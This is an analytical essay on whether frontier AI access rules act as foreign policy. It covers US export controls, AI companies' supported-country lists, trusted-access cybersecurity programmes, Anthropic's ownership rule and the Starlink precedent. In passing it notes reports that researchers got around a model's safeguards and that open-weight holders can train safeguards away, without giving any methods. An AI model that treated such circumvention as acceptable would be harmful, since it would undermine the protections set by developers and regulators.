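# Do Access Rules for Frontier AI Act as Foreign Policy?

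## How governments and companies decide who can use advanced AI

Access rules for frontier AI set the conditions for using frontier models or buying the computer chips needed to build and run them. Frontier models are those at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Governments write some of these rules, chiefly as export controls, which require official permission before goods, software or technology go to foreign places or people. The companies that build the models write the rest, mostly in their customer contracts. The rules sort users partly by country, which raises the question of whether a licensing office or a company's sales policy in effect makes foreign policy.

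A hospital's computer security team might want to find weaknesses in the patient-record system before an attacker does. AI models have become very good at this work, but which ones the team can use in December 2026 depends in part on where the hospital is.

A hospital in the United States can open an account with Anthropic, OpenAI or Google and start using their standard models the same day. Anthropic's generally available Claude models have safeguards that block most cybersecurity work because, as *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains, the skills that help a defender fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it. Standard Claude will still review the hospital's code and sort its security alerts. To analyse malware or confirm that a suspected flaw is real, the hospital's security team may need a trusted-access programme, which releases a model, or a version with fewer safeguards,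 to selected users only. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels. The lowest, Defense Access, suits most operators of critical infrastructure, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. Approved teams get Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI runs a comparable programme called Daybreak and requires separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, its specialised security model. A hospital that belongs to a public agency has another route, because on 30 November Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to vetted American public-sector teams in AWS GovCloud, an Amazon cloud region for US government work (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026).

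A German hospital gets nearly the same offer, without GovCloud. Germany is on all three companies' lists of supported countries, and neither trusted-access programme publishes a list of eligible countries. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI has partnerships with Germany and with EU institutions. Anthropic widened an earlier Mythos programme in June. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* reports that healthcare was one of the new members' sectors and, citing the Financial Times, that some of the new members were in Germany.

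Kenya is also on the three country lists, so a hospital in Nairobi can use the same standard models. Its chances of getting access to the restricted models are harder to judge. Neither company's published conditions exclude Kenyan applicants, but neither Axios nor Capital Brief named an African country among the partners. In guidance from October 2026, Anthropic listed an applicant's legal and regulatory environment, the risk of diversion and the risk that someone could compel access among the things it considered, but that passage was gone by December. The Nairobi team has to apply to find out. It could also hire a security firm that Anthropic has approved to work for clients, and would then receive finished reports without using the model itself. Money may be less of an obstacle than it was. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published in September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised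 access, training and support for essential services in the United States and abroad.

A hospital in Shanghai is in a different position because China is missing from Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* and from OpenAI's and Google's lists of supported countries. OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend accounts used from unlisted places. Google is a little less strict and suggests that developers outside its listed countries try Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses. The hospital can certainly use Chinese models, either on a Chinese provider's servers or as open-weight models, which anyone may download. If it runs a downloaded model on its own machines, no provider can close its account.

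As of late 2026, the strongest public models are American: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and are good but some months behind. The only competitors' models in Anthropic's published benchmark comparison for Fable 5.2 came from OpenAI and Google. In the GovCloud announcement, an executive of the consultancy Booz Allen called the discovery of software flaws "a clear U.S. advantage", although Booz Allen and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in that claim. Three companies under US jurisdiction therefore largely decide which of the most capable models the rest of the world can use, while Chinese developers provide many of the slightly weaker models available for download.

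### Chips, model weights and hosted access

Someone who wants to limit another party's use of AI can withhold the chips, the model weights or hosted access.

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised processors running for weeks or months, and serving it to the public takes even more. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the leading processors, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. The US government controls foreign sales through export licences, but it has much less control after delivery. It can block further orders, and the supplier can stop sending spare parts and software updates, but processors already delivered keep working until they fail or become too outdated to be useful. Customers who rent processors in someone else's data centre are more exposed, because the owner can end the rental.

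Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer. The weights are a large file that is easy to copy, so the developer's first decision, whether to keep them on guarded servers or publish them, matters most. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private. Publication is for practical purposes irreversible. The developer can take down the download page and declare the licence terminated, but existing copies still run, even offline, and a skilled holder can train away many of the model's safeguards. Holders don't get newer versions unless the developer publishes them.

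Governments have little experience controlling AI model weights. The US first restricted their export in January 2025, under the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which exempted open-weight models, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Trump administration announced within months that it would scrap the rule.

With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's servers, and customers send requests and receive answers through an app or a programming interface (API). The provider can cut off access within hours by changing settings on its own machines. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had disabled two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers after a US government directive. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the episode for corporate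 clients. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own software also faced interruptions. They could switch to Anthropic's other models, which stayed available, but they had no copy of the withdrawn ones.

Besides granting or refusing access, a company that hosts a model can offer it with stronger or weaker safeguards and limit how many people in an organisation get the weaker ones. Anthropic allows up to 75 approved users at its middle level and 25 at its highest. The host can also keep records of use. Anthropic retains data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse. A company that has sold a chip or published a model's weights normally has no comparable way to see how they are used.

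Access to one layer can sometimes make up for the lack of another. The Nairobi hospital doesn't need its own AI chips as long as a provider is willing to serve it. If the Shanghai hospital has a model's weights and enough computing power to run it, it can do without an American provider. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch.

### How US export control works

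The legal basis for most of this is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gave the president authority over exports of commercial goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items with both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. The State Department runs a separate set of regulations for most weapons and other military items.

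Most American exports need no licence, but some do, depending on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS lists controlled items with technical thresholds, which for AI chips are based largely on computing performance. It also lists foreign companies and institutions that exporters may not supply without permission. The intended use alone can make a licence necessary. In 2025 guidance summarised by Jenner & Block, BIS said that an exporter may need a licence for AI training chips if it knows that a model trained on them could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in an arms-embargoed country.

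The regulations also apply to goods outside the United States. A distributor in Malaysia may need a US licence to resell a controlled American chip to a buyer in China. The regulations can also cover foreign-made products that contain enough controlled American content or are made with American technology, so US rules can apply to a processor from a Taiwanese factory.

An exporter that needs a licence applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Much then depends on the review policy BIS has set for that item and destination. Under case-by-case review, officials consider the buyer, quantity, safeguards and intended use, with no presumed answer. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant shows why the sale deserves an exception. This is not formally a ban, but it tends to work like one because few sellers will build a business that depends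 on exceptions.

BIS can move a product or a country from one policy to the other without new legislation, and it can suspend or revoke a licence it has granted. Either step can stop a shipment that is still in the warehouse but cannot bring back one that has arrived. A wilful violation of the rules can lead to up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can legally count as an export. If a company in California shows controlled chip designs to an engineer who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to India, and the company may need the same licence it would need to send the designs there. Permanent residents of the United States, refugees and people granted asylum do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

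Regulators designed the deemed-export concept for know-how such as blueprints and source code. It fits hosted AI poorly because chatbot users receive answers while the model's weights stay on the provider's servers. The June 2026 directive nevertheless covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Greenberg Traurig warned clients that deemed-export duties could extend to foreign staff who reach a controlled model indirectly, for instance through an automated workflow. An ordinary customer account contains an email address and a payment card, neither of which reliably establishes citizenship. Anthropic shut off the two models for everyone without trying to separate customers by nationality.

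### Terms of service, and how companies check their customers

Terms of service are a private contract that the customer accepts on opening an account, and no agency has to approve them first. An American company can generally refuse to serve a country, an industry or a single firm for its own reasons, within the limits of sanctions, discrimination and competition law. A customer who breaks the terms may lose the account and could in principle face a civil lawsuit. Criminal penalties apply only if the conduct also breaks a law.

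The contract gives the customer little assurance of access. OpenAI says that buying its services does not guarantee admission to Daybreak. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw programme access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A hospital that Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence, whereas an exporter that BIS turns down can appeal within the Commerce Department under published procedures.

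Whatever these contracts say, the company must refuse anyone export law bars, and it may also refuse others the law would let it serve. In some cases, the government's opinion already affects whom the company accepts. For example, Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, its highest level, in collaboration with the US government.

A company can enforce its access rules only to the extent that it can check whether users meet them. To check location, providers can look at a connection's internet address, a phone number's country code and a card's billing address. These checks catch casual users, but a determined user can route traffic through a server in a permitted country and pay with a foreign card, or buy access from a reseller.

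Identity checks vary with the stakes. An ordinary account may require very little. For its cyber programme, Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations for their legal name, address and business registration number. Administrators seeking access through a cloud service such as Amazon's or Google's must also run a setup command to prove they control the cloud account.

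Ownership is the hardest of these to establish. A registration number shows where a company is incorporated but may not reveal who controls it, and the controlling shareholder can sit behind several holding companies in different countries. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic reported that firms from restricted regions, including China, were still reaching its services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. It argued that laws in the restricted regions could compel these firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operated. Anthropic responded with a rule on ownership, which it can enforce only by identifying a customer's owners through registries, the customer's own declarations and its own investigations.

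## When an access rule counts as foreign policy

Anthropic justified its ownership rule with a judgement about foreign governments, much as a foreign ministry might. A company might instead exclude a country because fraud is common there and few people would pay. A person trying to open an account sees the same refusal either way, so it is hard to tell from a rule's wording whether it amounts to foreign policy.

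### Effect, purpose and authority

An access rule is de facto foreign policy if it functions as foreign policy even though no one adopted it as such. Three separate tests help identify such rules.

A rule passes the effect test if it changes what a state can do or how states treat each other. Keeping the best models for finding software flaws from a country's cyber-defence agency might do both, while shutting out a few thousand hobbyists does neither. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026), which cites Politico, reported that President Trump would arrive at the alliance's July summit with unusual leverage because the US government decides which allies get the most advanced models. The best evidence of an effect is how excluded governments respond, such as by offering something in return for access or paying for a replacement.

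An access rule passes the purpose test if it rests on a judgement about a state, such as its intentions, laws or alliances, and not only on legal duty or cost. Companies do talk about rival states. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "The United States has got to lead in A.I.", and Google as describing a "global AI competition". But some of this language comes from submissions to the US government on AI policy, where a company has good reason to stress the national interest, and it doesn't explain why a particular country is missing from a particular list. Internal records would be better evidence, as would a list that changes when a country's politics change but its market doesn't.

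A rule passes the authority test if a government commands it, approves it or relies on it. Commands usually leave a document, but approval may be given in a phone call. Reliance is even harder to see, because it can consist of not passing a law. For example, if no large American company sells chatbot access in China, Congress has little reason to forbid such sales.

A rule that passes the effect and purpose tests works as foreign policy, and the authority test shows whose policy it is. If no government backs the rule, the company has a small foreign policy of its own. A rule that passes the effect test but fails the purpose test is ordinary business or regulation with consequences abroad.

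Economic statecraft is a government's deliberate use of economic tools, such as sanctions, tariffs, aid or export controls, to get something from other states. It is a narrower idea than de facto foreign policy, which can include rules that no government planned.

### Five cases

| Access rule | Effect on states | Judgement about states | Government authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoblock required by sanctions | Usually | Yes, made by the government | Yes, in published law |
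| Launch delayed by regulatory cost | Small | No | No |
| Exclusion the law does not require | Depends on substitutes | Often | Unclear |
| Cutoff ordered by a government | Likely | Depends on the reason | Yes |
| Customer list approved informally | Likely | Unclear | Disputed |

A geoblock blocks connections from a given territory. If an American company blocks Iranian users because sanctions forbid it to serve them, the rule is official rather than de facto foreign policy, because the US government made and published the judgement about Iran and the company is complying with the law.

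Companies often over-comply with sanctions, doing more than the rules require. Banks, for instance, have refused payments for food and medicine bound for Iran that US law allows, because a mistake could cost them far more than the business was worth. This extra caution fails the purpose test because the banks are trying to avoid losses. But if officials know that banks are refusing lawful trade and choose not to reassure them, the government is relying on the banks' caution to get a wider embargo than it adopted. The purpose behind that wider embargo is then partly the government's own.

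Suppose a company releases a new assistant in the United States in March but waits until July in the European Union because its lawyers need four months to work through European privacy law. That delay is a commercial choice. Holding the product back to get the law changed would look more like foreign policy. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models during a dispute over taxes or content moderation. One way to distinguish the two cases is to check whether the launch depends on finishing the legal work or on winning a concession from the government.

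Exclusions that no law requires are the hardest to classify, and several of the rules companies apply to China appear to be of this kind. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) explain in *Sovereign by necessity?* that before June 2026, US law had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export. Anthropic's ownership rule passes the purpose test on the company's stated reasons. The rule's effect depends on how well the excluded companies can manage with other models, and its authority depends on contacts with government that outsiders mostly can't see.

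A government-ordered cutoff passes the authority test by definition, but its purpose still needs checking. According to Anthropic's description, quoted in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the June 2026 directive covered "any foreign national", so it treated British and Chinese users alike. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists three competing explanations for the directive: that Anthropic had shared a model with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission, that the administration was escalating an older quarrel with Anthropic over military use, and that researchers had got around the model's safeguards. The South Korean explanation would point to a judgement about who abroad may have the technology, the quarrel to domestic politics, and the safeguards explanation to a safety concern.

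In the last case, officials influence a company's customer list without issuing an order. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story, reported in July that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, but a White House official told it that the White House does not approve private companies' AI releases. Both accounts could be true if officials only make requests, since a company that depends on government goodwill may treat a request as an instruction. If a company accepted a customer and then dropped it after an official objected, that would be strong evidence of authority. If officials only received the list, the company would still be deciding who gets access.

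### Chokepoints and surveillance

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) give the best-known theory of how commercial networks become tools of state power. They observe that global networks tend to develop a few hubs that handle most of the traffic, because newcomers connect to whatever already has the most connections and many services become more useful as more people join. Businesses build these hubs to save money or win customers, and governments later discover that they can use the hubs against other countries.

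Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. A group of European and American banks built it in the 1970s because they didn't want to depend on a system that a New York competitor was developing. It carried its first message in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries, and its original members had come to depend on it.

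A government with power over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a few guards could watch everyone. Doing either requires physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to exploit it. In 2019 the United States and its allies had both the jurisdiction and the institutions for financial messaging. On the internet, the US government could make companies hand over information but had no institution for cutting another state off.

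Hosted AI models suit both uses, because a provider can record requests as well as refuse them. The June directive showed that export-control law can be the institution a state uses to cut off access. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the directive as closing a chokepoint, and note that the hub here is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure behind them rather than a network.

That difference probably matters more than they suggest. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it. A hospital gains very little from other hospitals using the same AI model, and it can change supplier without persuading anyone else to move. Farrell and Newman distinguish network power from the older problem of a country relying on another for a good it can't get elsewhere. They say their theory is unlikely to apply to commodities with many suppliers and no need for a shared network. Frontier AI has few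 suppliers and fairly weak ties among its users, which makes it look more like the older kind of dependence. Drezner (2020) says in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* that countries generally find that kind easier to escape.

Drezner's main criticism is that controlling a hub makes governments more likely to attempt coercion but doesn't guarantee success. US financial sanctions on Iran and Venezuela had not produced concessions when he wrote, although threatening foreign companies with penalties had worked against European allies. He also warns that analysts have stretched the word "weaponized" to cover almost anything. He expects control to be fragile in industries prone to disruptive innovation and more durable where entry requires huge fixed investments. Frontier AI has both features, so his criticism doesn't settle how long American control will last.

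Even an unused chokepoint can change what states do, because likely targets prepare for its use. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The US government deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, and China built BeiDou. These responses are enough for American control of GPS to pass the effect test.

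### Technology companies as powers, and the Starlink precedent

Farrell and Newman are mainly interested in what governments do with private hubs. The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in 2021 that the companies had become powers themselves. *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, his summary of that argument, describes the largest technology companies as sovereign over digital space and as competing directly with states for geopolitical influence. His evidence included what companies did in the days after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Without an order from any government, Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network that rioters had used.

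The international relations scholar Stephen Walt replied that companies ultimately depend on rules that governments write and enforce. In an extract published in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021), he cited the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, which suddenly couldn't get the chips it needed because a government had blocked the sales. Bremmer had already conceded part of this, acknowledging that data centres and staff are in some country's territory and subject to its laws. By 2025 he had changed his thesis, arguing in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* that company power and state power in the United States were fusing. This later version fits frontier AI better, but it also makes the authority test harder to apply, because a company and a government that want the same thing have little need to give each other orders.

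Bremmer's strongest example is Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. SpaceX sent terminals to Ukraine within days of Russia's 2022 invasion, and the service helped keep the country online. Later that year, Ukraine wanted coverage around Crimea for a naval drone attack on Russian ships. In Bremmer's account, Musk refused to extend it because he feared escalation, and the Pentagon could not change his mind. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson had made the more serious claim that Musk ordered existing coverage disabled.

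Reuters reported a separate episode in July 2025. Three people familiar with the order said that Musk told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage over part of the Kherson region in September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. According to Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*, the area was near Beryslav, where Ukrainian troops were trying to encircle Russian forces. The reported motive was again fear of nuclear escalation. Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* reports that the troops lost communications and could no longer see through their drones. SpaceX disputed the Reuters report.

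If the report is right, the shutdown easily passes the effect test, since it hindered an army in the field. It also passes the purpose test, because it was based on a prediction of how Russia would respond to defeat. Authority is the open question. Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon in a panic and got few explanations, according to the Reuters text in The Asian Age (2025), and Reuters could not establish whether American officials discussed the outage with Musk. On the available evidence, one businessman made a wartime decision that a government would normally make.

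An AI company could threaten to cut off access for an army or ministry that had built its work around the company's hosted model. The threat would be weaker if another provider could take over quickly.

### The argument and its weak points

The argument that frontier access rules are foreign policy has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Access to frontier models gives a country an advantage over countries without it.
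2. The rules sort users by state.
3. The sorting reflects judgements about those states.
4. Excluded countries cannot easily find a substitute.
5. The rules therefore function as foreign policy.

One objection to the claim about national advantage is that countries benefit from AI by using it widely, and may not need the newest model for that. Segal reports that middle powers such as India, Japan and South Korea hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. The claim is strongest in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders compete directly and a small difference in ability may decide who finds a flaw first. But Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that even there, most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems. Researchers could test the claim in cybersecurity by giving similar security teams models of different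 strength and counting the serious flaws each team finds and fixes. For the wider economy, they would need to compare productivity in similar firms with and without frontier access.

Supported-region lists plainly sort applicants by state. Trusted-access programmes do so less obviously, since they vet organisations one at a time and may give more weight to a hospital's security practices than to its location. Nationality can also affect access without a list. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that different countries could receive different versions of the same American system. Application records would settle whether trusted-access programmes sort by state if they showed how often a company accepted applicants who differed only in country.

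A sceptic would say that companies leave countries out because of sanctions risk, fraud or the cost of support, and give little thought to politics. The American government may not be ranking friends and rivals carefully either. In June, Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), relaying another outlet's report, said the administration would refuse even its closest economic partners access to Anthropic's most advanced models. If that is right, the administration was then mainly distinguishing Americans from everyone else, which is still a judgement about states, though a crude one. The best test of the companies' motives would be to compare two countries with similar markets and legal risks but different relations with Washington. If a company serves only the friendlier one, cost is unlikely to explain the choice.

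Critics most often attack the premise about substitution. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) argues that the June restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. Chinese open-weight models are the usual example. The strength of this objection depends on how well the best available substitute does a particular job, how much more it costs and how long a user needs to switch. The answer may well differ between a ministry's translation service and its cyber-defence unit. Download figures can't settle the question, because people may choose a free model for tasks that don't need a frontier one.

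Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a pattern of exclusions doesn't have to be anyone's policy. Three companies could exclude the same country after separate discussions, with no shared aim and nothing they want that country to do. For governments, the most persuasive evidence of an aim is a bargain. Woodward and Rogoyski call the use of model access to win political cooperation "alignment diplomacy", and report that the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. The equivalent for a company would be adding a country to its supported list after that country's government agreed to something the company or the US government wanted.

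## Country lists and ownership rules set by AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a web page that lists, in alphabetical order, the countries where people may use their services. A reader can find the exclusions only by checking which countries are missing. The pages give no reason for any omission, and OpenAI says it does not publish a separate list of unsupported countries. The comparison below uses Anthropic's list as of April 2026 and the other two as of June.

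| Country or territory | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Hong Kong, Macau | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Venezuela | Missing | Missing | Listed |
| Kosovo | Missing | Missing | Listed |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | Missing | Listed | Missing |
| Central African Republic, DR Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Yemen | Missing | Listed | Listed |

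Leaving aside Kosovo and the two Chinese territories, Anthropic omits 21 countries, Google nine and OpenAI eight. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* omits the same places as its API list. Ethiopia and DR Congo, the most populous countries that only Anthropic omits, together have well over 200 million people. Google's list includes the uninhabited Heard Island and McDonald Islands.

### Which absences the law explains

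American sanctions forbid most services to Cuba, Iran and North Korea, which largely explains why those countries are missing from the companies' lists. The sanctions also cover Crimea and the Russian-held parts of Donetsk and Luhansk, which is probably why OpenAI supports Ukraine only "with certain exceptions".

It is less clear why the other countries are missing from all three lists. US restrictions on Russia and Belarus are broad and cover some business software, but they are not a full embargo. The United States ended its main sanctions programme on Syria in mid-2025, yet Syria was still on none of the lists about a year later. Some export controls and Syria's designation as a state sponsor of terrorism remained, so the companies may have had legal reasons for caution. They may also have been slow to update their lists.

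The law probably doesn't explain the differences between the lists, because all three companies answer to the same US authorities. If OpenAI and Google openly serve Ethiopia, sanctions probably don't stop Anthropic from doing so. By the same reasoning, Anthropic and OpenAI could serve Venezuela, and Google could serve Myanmar. They might have to pay to screen out sanctioned officials and banks, but whether to do so is a business decision. At least 14 of the 21 absences from Anthropic's list therefore look deliberate.

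China is the most important country that US law has generally left AI companies free to serve, but Chinese law gives foreign companies reasons to stay away. Since August 2023, anyone offering generative AI to the Chinese public has had to follow rules on political content, and many services need a security assessment and registration. The Chinese authorities also block ChatGPT.

Hong Kong is harder to explain this way. It has a fairly open internet, the mainland's generative AI rules don't apply there, and it is a rich financial centre much like Singapore, which all three companies serve. The obvious difference is sovereignty. Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, and Washington stopped treating the territory separately from China in export controls the same year. Because the two markets are similar but have different relations with Washington, comparing them comes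 close to an ideal test. The difference in access suggests a judgement about the Chinese state, although the security law also creates legal risks that a company wouldn't face in Singapore.

Some gaps probably have nothing to do with politics. Kosovo is missing from two of the lists, although its government is among the most pro-American in Europe. The cause may be clerical, since Kosovo has no official code in the international standard that many software companies use for country menus. Canada was also missing when Anthropic opened its Claude.ai chatbot to users in 95 countries in 2023, but was added later. VentureBeat noted at the time of the launch that Google's Bard chatbot wasn't available in Canada either, although ChatGPT was. A slow launch can explain a gap of a few months, but is unlikely to explain one that lasts for years at all three companies.

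### OpenAI's 2024 block on China

Before mid-2024, many Chinese developers used OpenAI's API even though China was not on its list of supported countries. In June 2024, OpenAI told them it would block API traffic from unsupported places starting on 9 July. The list had not changed, so OpenAI was choosing to enforce an existing rule, and it gave no detailed public reason. Chinese model companies, including Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu, quickly offered free credits or help moving software to their own models. The block thus sent customers to the Chinese industry that American policy was trying to hold back.

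OpenAI's restrictions on access from China did not cover Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Microsoft said in 2024 that its offer to eligible customers in China had not changed. It is unclear whether Microsoft still sells the models there in late 2026.

The countries where a cloud company offers a model can therefore differ from those the model's developer supports. Anthropic has tried to prevent this by contract. Its terms (Anthropic, 2024) allowed customers who bought Claude through Google's Vertex AI to use it only in countries on Anthropic's list, so Google's advice that developers elsewhere try Vertex did not help those who wanted Claude. Microsoft offers Claude according to the country of the customer's billing account and names Belarus and Russia as exceptions. A multinational company can often choose the country where it is billed.

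OpenAI has since added other checks. Its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that someone who opened an account in a supported country may have trouble logging in while travelling in an unsupported one. OpenAI also blocks customers who use payment methods from outside its supported countries. From 20 November, OpenAI planned to screen third-party services that give users direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

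All these checks concern where a customer is, where the money comes from or who passes on the access, so the Singapore office of a Chinese company can satisfy them without lying.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

On 4 September 2025, Anthropic barred organisations from using its products, wherever they operate, if their ownership puts them under the control of a place where it does not offer those products. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places. The 50% figure is only one example of control, so a smaller shareholding could also trigger the ban, for instance if it came with the right to appoint the board.

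Anthropic warned that governments could compel these companies to hand over data, and that subsidiaries could use Claude to build applications for hostile militaries. Subsidiaries could also copy Claude's abilities through distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and compete with US and allied technology companies. Anthropic said the rule fitted its commitment to making AI advance "democratic interests". In the same announcement, it called for strong export controls to keep authoritarian states from developing frontier AI, and for faster energy projects in the United States.

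Some of these reasons justify an ownership test better than others. Legal compulsion reaches a subsidiary through its parent company, so it makes sense to ask who the parent is. But a customer from any country can distill a model, and Anthropic's 2024 terms already forbade Vertex customers to use its services to train competing models without permission. An ownership rule means Anthropic doesn't have to catch each offender, but it also excludes subsidiaries that only want help with ordinary work such as accounting. The argument about competition partly serves Anthropic's own interests, since it is one of the American companies the rule protects.

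An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times in September 2025 that the rule would also reduce the company's revenue by an amount in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then a little over $5 billion, so the loss would have been a few per cent of the total. The estimate came from the company, which had an interest in showing that it was making a sacrifice.

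RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* called Anthropic's ownership rule an industry first. China is the only country Anthropic named in its announcement, but The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* pointed out that the rule also applied to other countries the United States classifies as adversaries. Taken literally, the rule goes much further and covers owners from every unsupported region. Under the list as it stood in April 2026, a software company in Nairobi would lose access if an Ethiopian bank owned most of it, and so would a firm in Albania with a parent company in Kosovo. Anthropic's stated reasons have little to do with either case, and it seems to have reused a list of places where it didn't sell to identify owners it didn't trust.

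Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) links to a separate Supported Regions Policy, and the updated rules took effect on 12 November 2026. *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026), in the Russian business daily Kommersant, described the change as a tightening and said that organisations under Russian control would lose access to Claude through the Claude.ai chatbot, the API and cloud platforms. But Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) said the rule had been in place since the previous year.

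Enforcement has been uneven. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government ID and a selfie. The policy depends on where users live and who owns their company, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) does not list nationality among the policy's criteria. But some users said they lost their accounts after showing a Chinese passport, including one who passed a review on 31 October and failed a second on 12 November. Others showed Chinese passports and kept their access. These are individual reports, and as of 12 November Anthropic had not published the total number of checks or closures, so it is hard to tell whether passports influenced the decisions or whether the closed accounts had other warning signs.

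### An example from Singapore

Suppose a payments company in Hangzhou owns 80% of a holding company in Singapore, and the holding company owns 60% of a Singapore lender. The lender's staff, customers and servers are all in Singapore. It wants to use Claude to answer customer emails.

Multiplying the percentages puts the Hangzhou company's indirect stake in the lender at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, or 48%, which is below Anthropic's threshold. A second method counts the whole 60% as Chinese, because the Hangzhou company owns a majority of the holding company, which owns a majority of the lender. Anthropic did not say in its announcement which method it uses. With either one, it could turn the lender away under its wider test of control, because the Hangzhou company can choose the holding company's directors, who can choose the lender's.

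The answer is less certain if the holding company reduces its stake in the lender to exactly half and a Singaporean investor owns the rest. The holding company would no longer own "more than 50%", so Anthropic would have to find out who runs the business. If the holding company keeps only 20% and has no special voting rights, the lender should qualify.

In July 2026 the Free Press Journal, relaying a Financial Times investigation, reported that Ant, a Chinese financial technology company, had given employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, reportedly reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions used through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Other Chinese companies used foreign subsidiaries' accounts on Microsoft's Azure. According to the report, these practices broke Anthropic's terms but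 not American or Chinese law. Anthropic responded that it bans accounts that violate its policy, and it has been looking for clues such as the time zone on a user's computer.

### The government's own ownership rules

The US Treasury used a 50% ownership threshold before Anthropic did. It applies the threshold to its main sanctions list, which names people and organisations that Americans may not do business with. If listed parties together own half or more of a company, Americans must treat that company as if it were listed too. The rule also applies down a chain of ownership. If a listed person owns half of one company, and that company owns half of another, both are covered, even though the person's indirect share of the second is only a quarter. Unlike Anthropic's rule, the Treasury's doesn't cover companies that a listed party controls with a smaller stake, although the Treasury advises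 caution in dealing with them.

The Commerce Department's trade restrictions on a listed company, by contrast, historically did not extend to its subsidiaries merely because of ownership, according to the law firm Fenwick. A Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List, the department's main list of restricted foreign parties, could in principle buy through an unlisted subsidiary.

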